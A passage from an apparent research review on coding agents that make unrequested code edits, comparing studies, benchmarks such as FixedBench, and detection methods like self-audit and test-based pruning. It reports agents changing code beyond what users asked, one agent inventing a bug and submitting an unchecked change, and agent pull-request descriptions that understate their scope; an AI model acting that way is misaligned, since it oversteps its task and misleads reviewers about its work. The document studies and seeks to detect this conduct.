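In an invented example, an issue describes two problems, but the tests cover only the first. The developer's patch has two code blocks for each problem. The agent's patch has three blocks that the tests need and one check that nobody requested.

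| | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks needed by the tests | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Blocks needed under the stricter oracle | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 3 of 4 (0.75) |

The developer gets no credit for solving the second problem when only the tests are used. With the stricter oracle the developer does, so the agent falls behind even though its own score hasn't changed. In the real data, the stricter oracle reclassified 84% of developers' unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of agents'.

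However, the stricter oracle is biased towards developers because it uses the developer's patch as the reference. Any block in that patch with a visible effect counts as needed, even if the issue never asked for it. An agent's block counts as needed only if its effect matches the behaviour of the developer's patch. The deficit therefore partly measures how often agents make different choices from developers.

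A third version applies the same rule to both groups, counting every change in behaviour as needed. Agents then lead by 0.8 points. But it would also count the shorter timeout in the retry patch as needed, so it measures only how much inert code each group leaves.

None of the three comparisons shows whether agents or developers add more unwanted code. To find out, people would have to read the issue and judge each block. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for this but have no human labels yet.

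### What the code score leaves out

The code score excludes configuration and dependency files. If each of the seven edits in the retry patch is one block, the whole patch scores 1/7, but its code score is 1/5 because the notes file and the entry for the retry library don't count. An agent could add ten unused packages to the manifest without lowering its code score.

The published rules count even requirements.txt, which lists a project's packages, as documentation because its name ends in .txt. The code scores therefore don't cover unrequested packages or edits to settings files, though both can affect security and production behaviour.

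### Function repairs with a known smallest fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 correct Python functions. The smallest fix was known in advance because it only had to undo those bugs, so the researchers did not have to treat a developer's patch as the ideal.

They measured edit size in tokens, the names, symbols and keywords that make up code. Let *C* be the function with the bug, *G* the smallest fix and *M* the model's version. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

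*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

If the function has 100 tokens and the fix replaces one, the fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same fix and also adds 100 tokens of input checks, its distance is 101/200, or 0.505, and its excess is 0.495.

Across the leading models, successful repairs had an average excess of 0.195. In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and handling for missing values. The one-line fix passed the same five tests.

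Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at 530 successful repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A language model labelled 64.2% of them as adding broad checks or fallbacks, 34.7% as changing outputs or side effects, and 23.6% as adding features such as plots. In a separate sample of 100 large repairs, a person judged that 82.3% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and that the rest were valid fixes that took a different approach.

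The request may have encouraged some additions, because it ended with "Fix and complete my function." When the researchers added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131. The share of functions repaired correctly also rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra code probably wasn't helping.

Training can reduce over-editing too. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for repairs that passed the tests and stayed close to the smallest fix. On unfamiliar types of bug, its average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when they rewarded only correctness. The model rewarded only for correctness also repaired slightly fewer functions.

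These results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues, because reverting blocks can't detect an oversized rewrite. If a model replaces a whole function to fix one line, the new function counts as one needed block, and the patch can still score 1.

It's less clear how often agents make extra edits in full projects. The functions averaged about ten lines, and the models had no surrounding project to take into account. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than developers did.

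### Patch size across 28 systems

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found much larger patches on the same benchmark. It compared successful patches by 28 systems with the developers' fixes. In the median system, patches changed 121.78% more lines, touched 13.06% more files and added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through the code).

Tests and scripts for reproducing bugs account for some of the extra size. The four systems with the largest patches also included such files most often. But five systems never included them, and their patches were still 18% to 98% larger than the developers'.

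The two studies also average their results differently. Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and average the ratios, so a few extra lines on a tiny fix can raise the average a lot. For code, Goel and colleagues divide the model's total lines by the developers' total. Suppose the developer changes 2 lines in one task and 100 in another, while the agent changes 6 and 90. The ratios are 3 and 0.9, so by the first method the agent's patches are 95% larger on average. By the second method, the agent changed 96 lines and the developer 102, so the agent's total is about 6% smaller.

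Both figures are useful. A reviewer who expected a two-line fix and receives six lines has more to read, even if the agent saves lines elsewhere. Goel and colleagues' data is more relevant to current agents, because Luo and colleagues took their patches from a November 2025 leaderboard.

Systems explicitly told to make small changes produced patches just as large as systems that were not (208.83% larger than the developers' patches with the instruction, 191.39% without). This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the systems also differed in their models and in how they worked. Zhu and colleagues tested the same models with and without the instruction, so their result is better evidence that it works.

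### Requests that need no code change

All these studies have to separate extra edits from a necessary fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fix. Its benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the developer's patch already applied. The agent receives the original issue and should leave the code unchanged, though it may edit tests, comments and documentation.

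The five models made undesirable code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the latest commit in the project's history contained the fix. The instructions made a large difference for the two models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested further:

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 left code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
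| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The agents did much better when the instructions told them to check for the bug and also made clear that they could finish without changing anything. Telling them only to check wasn't enough. A post by ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, describes a run in which GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then made up a bug in unrelated code and submitted a change without checking whether it did anything.

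Permission to stop also led agents to skip more edits that were needed. In another 150 tasks, the project contained a failed attempt at a fix, so the agent needed to edit the code. Given the issue alone, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the last instruction in the table, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

FixedBench is the clearest evidence that agents edit code without a good reason. Already fixed issues are common enough to matter, since Gloaguen and colleagues cite a study in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of bug reports. But FixedBench's 35% to 65% rate applies only to already fixed issues, not to ordinary requests. Its models are also older than most of those Goel and colleagues tested.

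The changes were not necessarily harmful. A model reviewed Sonnet's unsuccessful runs and labelled 87.1% of them as containing an "unrelated fix". It had been told to use this label when an agent fixed a problem similar to the one in the issue. Some of these similar problems may have been real bugs, and under Cognition's criteria for thoroughness, an agent would get credit for fixing the same bug in a similar part of the code. However, 47.1% of the unsuccessful runs contained an edit with no effect on behaviour, which gives a reviewer more to read for no benefit.

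### Clean-up during other work

Supporters of extra edits can also point to how human developers work. In *Opportunistic Refactoring*, Fowler argues that anyone who notices unclear code should fix it immediately or within a few minutes. He calls this the camp site rule, under which developers always leave the code in a better state than they found it. If developers postpone every small improvement until someone requests it, many will never happen.

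Developers seem to follow this advice. *Refactoring Runaway* examined patches for 128 Java issues, none of which mainly asked for refactoring. It found refactoring in 36.72% of the human patches and 21.43% of the agents' patches. A rule that rejected all unrequested clean-up would have rejected more than a third of the human patches.

The same paper describes clean-up that went badly wrong. In one project, the task was to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the agent added so much defensive code that a maintainer told it to limit its changes to the "absolute minimum". Agents' patches were also less likely to compile if they contained refactoring, although the agents in the study used models that are now old.

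These examples support the reply that the user should decide which clean-up to accept. A developer who tidies a file often knows the project and will have to maintain the result. When an agent tidies a file, the user has to review code they weren't expecting and may not know why it changed.

Developers who use agents seem to want this control. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them and found that they stepped in when an agent changed more than they had requested. The survey also asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and over half of the responses called for limits on agents' actions, a clear view of those actions, or a way to undo them. The sample wasn't designed to represent all developers.

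Asking permission for every small improvement would be tiresome and could take longer than reviewing the edit. Google's guide offers a workable compromise. Developers may fix a local variable's name as part of another change, but should usually put larger refactoring in a separate change. An agent that followed this rule could submit the rewritten proxy branch as its own pull request, so the user could merge the retry immediately and decide about the rewrite later.

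## Which methods find unrequested edits, and how many false alarms they raise

An unrequested edit must be identified in the diff before an agent can put it in a separate pull request. Goel and colleagues tried three ways of identifying such edits in successful SWE-bench Verified patches. None used the fail-to-pass tests, because a user making an ordinary request rarely has tests for it yet.

### Stopping early, self-audit and pruning

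The simplest method, stopping the agent the first time all its own tests pass, hardly helps. In 3,031 patches that agents had kept editing after that point, most of the unneeded code was already there, and going back to the earlier version cut the number of code blocks only from 7,419 to 7,269.

In a self-audit, the model gets the issue and its own finished diff, and must justify each block of the diff or remove it. The model doesn't run any code during the audit.

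Pruning relies on tests instead:

1. Find the test command that the agent used, and run it twice on the finished patch to confirm that it passes reliably.
2. Revert one code block, then run the agent's tests and the project's existing regression tests.
3. If they all pass, leave the block out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue with the next block, but never remove the last one.

If an agent adds the same safety check in two places, pruning removes one copy. Because removals accumulate, a test that covers the check would then fail without the other copy, so pruning keeps it if such a test exists.

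Goel and colleagues grade each removal with their stricter oracle, which uses the developer's patch as well as the tests. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks | 13,729 | 5,060 |
| Blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
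| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still pass | 98.2% | 89.1% |
| **For every 100 unneeded blocks** | | |
| Correctly removed | 35 | 67 |
| Missed | 65 | 33 |
| Needed blocks wrongly removed | 19 | 78 |

Pruning finds almost twice as much unneeded code, but it removes more needed blocks than unneeded ones.

Differences between the two samples may explain around half of the gap in precision between pruning and the self-audit. The self-audit covered nearly every patch, while pruning was possible only where the researchers could extract a separate test command from the agent's log and the command passed both times. Unneeded blocks made up about 17% of the self-audit's sample and 12% of pruning's, and the same error rates produce lower precision when a smaller share of blocks is unneeded. Pruning also wrongly removed about 10% of the needed blocks, compared with about 4% for the self-audit.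 If pruning kept the same error rates on the self-audit's sample, its precision would be about 56%.

The 89.1% also makes pruning look safer than it is. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one code block, which pruning never removes. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore all be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change. The self-audit removed something from 1,540 patches. If its 1.8% failure rate is a share of all 6,345, as the paper's wording suggests, it broke about 7% of the patches it changed.

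### Why pruning removes wanted code

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the HTTP client retry after a 503 and wait as long as the server's reply specifies. The agent writes both parts but tests only the retry. When pruning reverts the code for the wait, every test still passes, so the wait is removed even though the user asked for it. Goel and colleagues found that most wrong removals deleted code for behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones exercised.

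Results with different sets of tests support this explanation:

| Tests used for pruning | Unneeded blocks removed | Needed blocks removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests only | 269 | 951 | 22.0% |
| Agent's tests only | 395 | 602 | 39.6% |
| Both | 400 | 463 | 46.3% |

Existing tests work poorly on their own because developers wrote them before the request. In the retry patch, all 40 pass without the retry loop.

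The agent's own tests can also prevent pruning from removing unrequested code. If the agent writes a test that imports an exported helper by its public name, reverting the export makes that test fail, so pruning keeps the export. In a simulation on 6,724 patches, the agents' own tests prevented pruning from removing 617 of 2,717 unneeded blocks (22.7%).

One compromise is to remove a block only if pruning and the self-audit both select it. On the 2,344 patches with results from both methods, this had 67.7% precision and 27.1% recall, and 98.3% of the patches still passed. It is barely more precise than the self-audit alone, which was measured on a larger sample, and it finds even fewer of the unrequested edits.

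### What the self-audit gets right

The self-audit's low recall hides a useful ability to tell different kinds of code apart:

| Type of code block | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| Changes behaviour in a way the developer's patch doesn't | 40.5% |
| Changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, but no task test needs it | 14.7% |
| The task tests need it | 2.6% |

The task tests still pass when any block of the first two kinds is removed, so they can't tell the two kinds apart. Without seeing the developer's patch, the model dropped the first kind almost three times as often as the second. It probably told them apart by reading the issue. This is some of the best evidence that a reviewer who reads the request can distinguish edits that tests can't.

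These rates, combined with the earlier counts of each kind of block, give a rough estimate for 100 successful patches. The patches would contain about 24 unrequested changes in behaviour. The self-audit would find about 10 of these and miss about 14. It would also drop about four blocks that the tests need and three that match the developer's patch.

Those last three may not all be mistakes. Goel and colleagues count 425 removals as wrong, but only 266 of them took out something the task tests require. The other 159 count as wrong only because the developer's patch had the same behavior that was removed, and developers can also add things nobody requested. If all 159 were unrequested, the self-audit's precision would be 78.5%.

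Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found 22 in which the developer's pull request went beyond the issue, for example by fixing a second bug. The real number may be higher, because they relied mainly on how each pull request's text described the changes.

### Does "unneeded" point to the right code?

Goel and colleagues also checked whether the blocks that the tests don't need tend to be outside the functions that the developer's patch touched. They call any block outside those functions "outside-patch". Of 14,591 code blocks, 2,607 were outside-patch.

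They measured the match with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen outside-patch block scores higher than a randomly chosen other block, with ties counting as half.

The unneeded flag is either on or off, so its AUROC can be worked out by hand. It marks about 62% of outside-patch blocks and 18% of the others:

- It marks only the outside-patch block in 0.62 × 0.82 = 51% of pairs, which count in full.
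- It marks both or neither in (0.62 × 0.18) + (0.38 × 0.82) = 42% of pairs, which count as half.

That gives 0.51 + 0.21 = 0.72, consistent with the reported 0.718. Block size scores 0.478, slightly worse than chance, so looking for the largest blocks does not help find the extra ones.

Edit size is more useful for comparing two fixes for the same small bug. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. The majority chose the repair with less excess editing in 94.8% of decided cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. But those were repairs of whole short functions with a known smallest fix, and a reviewer of a real patch doesn't have that fix to compare against.

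An AUROC of 0.718 is modest, and 57% of the blocks the flag marked were in functions the developer had also changed. Location is an imperfect guide to scope. The log line in the retry patch could be in the same function as a developer's fix, while a valid fix in a different function would count as outside-patch. The developers' tests mostly target the code the developers changed, which probably raises the flag's score.

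### Reviewers that compare a change with its description

Two other studies test whether models notice that a change doesn't match a written description, and both grade the models against a more direct answer key than the developer's patch.

For *PAIChecker*, two people labelled 2,438 pull requests in the SWE-Gym dataset and found that 428 (17.6%) went beyond the linked issue. Models given a single prompt to identify those pull requests had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) between 55% and 69%. F1 rose to between 74% and 85% with PAIChecker, which has one agent compare scope and another check the result against the code. The self-audit's precision and recall give an F1 of 46%, and pruning's give 55%.

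PAIChecker's task was easier, though. It checked whole pull requests by human developers and flagged one only if its text explicitly described work beyond the issue. If an agent shortened the timeout and left that out of the description, PAIChecker would miss the change.

For *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took accurate commit messages, the short descriptions that developers attach to their changes, and made them inaccurate in seven ways. One was to remove any mention of a significant part of the change, which makes that part look like an unrequested edit. Six open models caught 86% of the inaccurate messages on average, but they also flagged 36% of the accurate ones.

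That false alarm rate would be a serious problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 diffs contain something that their description doesn't cover. At these rates, a model would flag about nine of those 10, along with 33 of the 90 diffs with accurate descriptions, so almost four out of five alarms would be false. The models were best at detecting wrong file paths and worst at detecting wrong statements of a change's purpose, and deciding whether an edit is in scope often requires judging its purpose. Newer models may well do better.

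### Four methods on the retry patch

The next table applies four methods to the six unrequested edits in the retry patch. In each cell, the first answer is whether the method detects the edit, and the second is whether it can identify the edit as unrequested. "If stated" means it can do so only if someone wrote down beforehand that such edits were not allowed. M means measurements on similar edits support the first answer, and R means the cell is based on reasoning alone.

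| Edit | Ordinary tests | Purpose-built tests | Diff rules | Rubric reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | No / no (R) | Yes / no (R) | Yes / if stated (R) | Yes / yes (M) |
| Shorter default timeout | No / no (M) | Yes / no (R) | Yes / if stated (R) | Yes / yes (R) |
| Unused retry library | No / no (R) | Yes / no (R) | Yes / if stated (R) | Yes / yes (M) |
| Exported helper | No / no (R) | Yes / no (R) | Yes / if stated (R) | Yes / yes (R) |
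| Full URLs in the log | No / no (R) | Yes / no (R) | Yes / if stated (M) | Only with a criterion on logging / yes (R) |
| Rewritten proxy branch | No / no (M) | Yes / no (M) | Yes / if stated (R) | Sometimes / yes (M) |

Only seven of the 24 cells have measurements behind them:

- For the timeout, the task tests missed about a third of the planted bugs that altered a constant.
- For the proxy branch, tests in a typical EDIT-Bench problem ran only 40% of the file, while the tests that DiffTestGen wrote ran an average of 90.7% of the changed lines.
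- For the log line, text-matching rules found 94% of changed log statements.
- For the notes file and the retry library, a model judge in *ANCHOR* agreed closely with people on constraints that a fixed rule could check, such as which dependencies and files were allowed.
- For the reviewer and the proxy branch, the closest evidence is the self-audit, which had no rubric and found 40.5% of unrequested changes in behaviour.

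These results come from different diffs, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The reviewer's second answers are the least certain part of the table because Gerek and colleagues validated their rubric scores mainly against test results.

### Rules to list the edits, a reviewer to match them

Rules and a reviewer could work together like this:

1. Save the user's request before the agent starts, along with any limits the user sets.
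2. When the agent finishes, have rules list every new file, dependency change, changed default, new public name and new log or telemetry call, as well as any changed lines that no test runs.
3. Give a reviewer the request, the list and access to the project. For each edit, the reviewer must quote the words that ask for it or name a requested behaviour that fails without it. Any other edit is unmatched.
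4. Revert each unmatched edit separately and run the tests. If one fails, send the edit back to the reviewer.
5. Show the user the remaining unmatched edits, so they can keep each one, drop it or move it to another pull request.

Applying the rules to the retry patch identifies all six extra edits. The reviewer finds nothing in the request about the notes file, the library or the log line. The exported helper is harder to judge because the retry loop calls it, but the loop would work just as well if the helper stayed internal, so the export doesn't match anything in the request.

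The timeout is unmatched if the user asked only for a retry, but if they also asked for a timeout of 10 seconds, the reviewer can quote those words. The proxy rewrite is unmatched unless it is the only way to make retries work through a proxy. The reviewer could support that claim with a test that fails on the old branch.

All 41 tests still pass after reverting any of the six edits, so no edit goes back to the reviewer. The first user sees six short questions instead of having to find the edits in the diff. Unlike pruning, the procedure doesn't delete code just because the tests pass without it.

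The reviewer should check the diff against the user's request rather than the agent's summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents' descriptions can understate the scope of a change or describe changes that aren't in the diff. Human descriptions can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 commit to event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, that added a package with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys. The commit message described a routine update, and nobody noticed the backdoor for months. A rule that flags new dependencies would have listed the package, but a reviewer would still have had to question it.

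User-set limits can also be too narrow. Eun and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a person or another agent to extend its limits when it finds it must edit a protected file. The user would then hear about the edit before the agent makes it.

Nobody seems to have measured this procedure as a whole, and the reviewer is probably its weak point. If rules list 94% of new log calls and the reviewer recognises 40.5% of the unrequested ones, as in the self-audit, the procedure would find only about 38% of unrequested log calls. A reviewer who looks at one listed edit at a time may do much better than a model auditing a whole diff. The rules also miss some edits, such as renaming an internal function that the tests run, so someone still has to look through the full diff.

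### The missing human labels

Goel and colleagues measured agreement with tests and developers' patches. To find out whether reviewers would also agree, they prepared 80 code blocks, 20 from developers' patches and 60 from agents' patches. Half of the blocks are needed to pass the tests. People will see the issue and the full patch with one block highlighted, and will label that block as required, over-editing or unsure.

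So far only two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have labelled the blocks, and they agreed on 72 of the 80. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.63, which is much less impressive than 90% agreement sounds. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0.63 therefore means that chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is about 0.73, which is possible only if each model gave the same label to at least 73% of the blocks. Passing the tests requires exactly half of the 80 blocks, so each model must disagree with the tests on at least 18. Goel and colleagues don't report which label was more common, so the models may have been either more lenient or stricter than the tests.

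The human labels may not be fully independent either. The study's own authors are doing the labelling, and they will see the models' labels first where the two models agree. Both models are also among the 18 whose patches the study grades. Goel and colleagues plan to report how often they override the models' labels, and to expand the sample to 200 blocks if they don't agree well enough with one another.

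### An experiment that would compare the methods

Even with those labels, each method would still have results from a different set of diffs. A direct comparison would plant known unrequested edits and run every method on the same diffs:

1. Collect 100 requests, each with a diff that the project's maintainers confirm contains nothing extra.
2. Make six copies of each diff and plant one edit in each copy: a stray file, a changed default, an unused package, a new public name, a revealing log line or a rewritten untested branch. Check that the existing tests still pass.
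3. For each planted edit, write a second version of the request that asks for it.
4. Run each method on all 700 diffs, and on the 600 planted ones a second time with the second request.
5. For each type of edit, report how many the method found, how many false alarms it raised and what it cost.

The second requests would show which methods see only the diff, because those methods would either miss the unrequested edit or raise a false alarm about the requested one.

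With 100 diffs of each type, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A method that raised no false alarms on 100 clean diffs could still have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

No published study seems to have compared methods for finding unrequested edits and measured their false alarms. Wynter came closest, by trying several methods on the same planted defects. She wrote the check for each defect before opening the pull request, confirmed that it didn't flag the original code, and kept the scoring separate from the checker. But the defects broke project rules, which a requested edit can do just as easily as an unrequested one, so her results don't show how well the methods distinguish between the two.

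Her results show why the types need separate scores. Without the checker, each model repaired the defect in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the code alone revealed it, but in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs when the defect broke an architecture rule. An average over both types would depend mostly on how many defects of each the researcher had planted.

The hardest part would be planting realistic edits, because obvious ones would make every method look good. Jiang and colleagues explain that studies of tangled changes often merge several real commits into one patch. The experiment could do the same with commits in which developers added log lines or new defaults. Agents' extra edits may still look different from developers', so the experiment would also need a smaller set of edits that agents made on their own, labeled by people who have read the requests.
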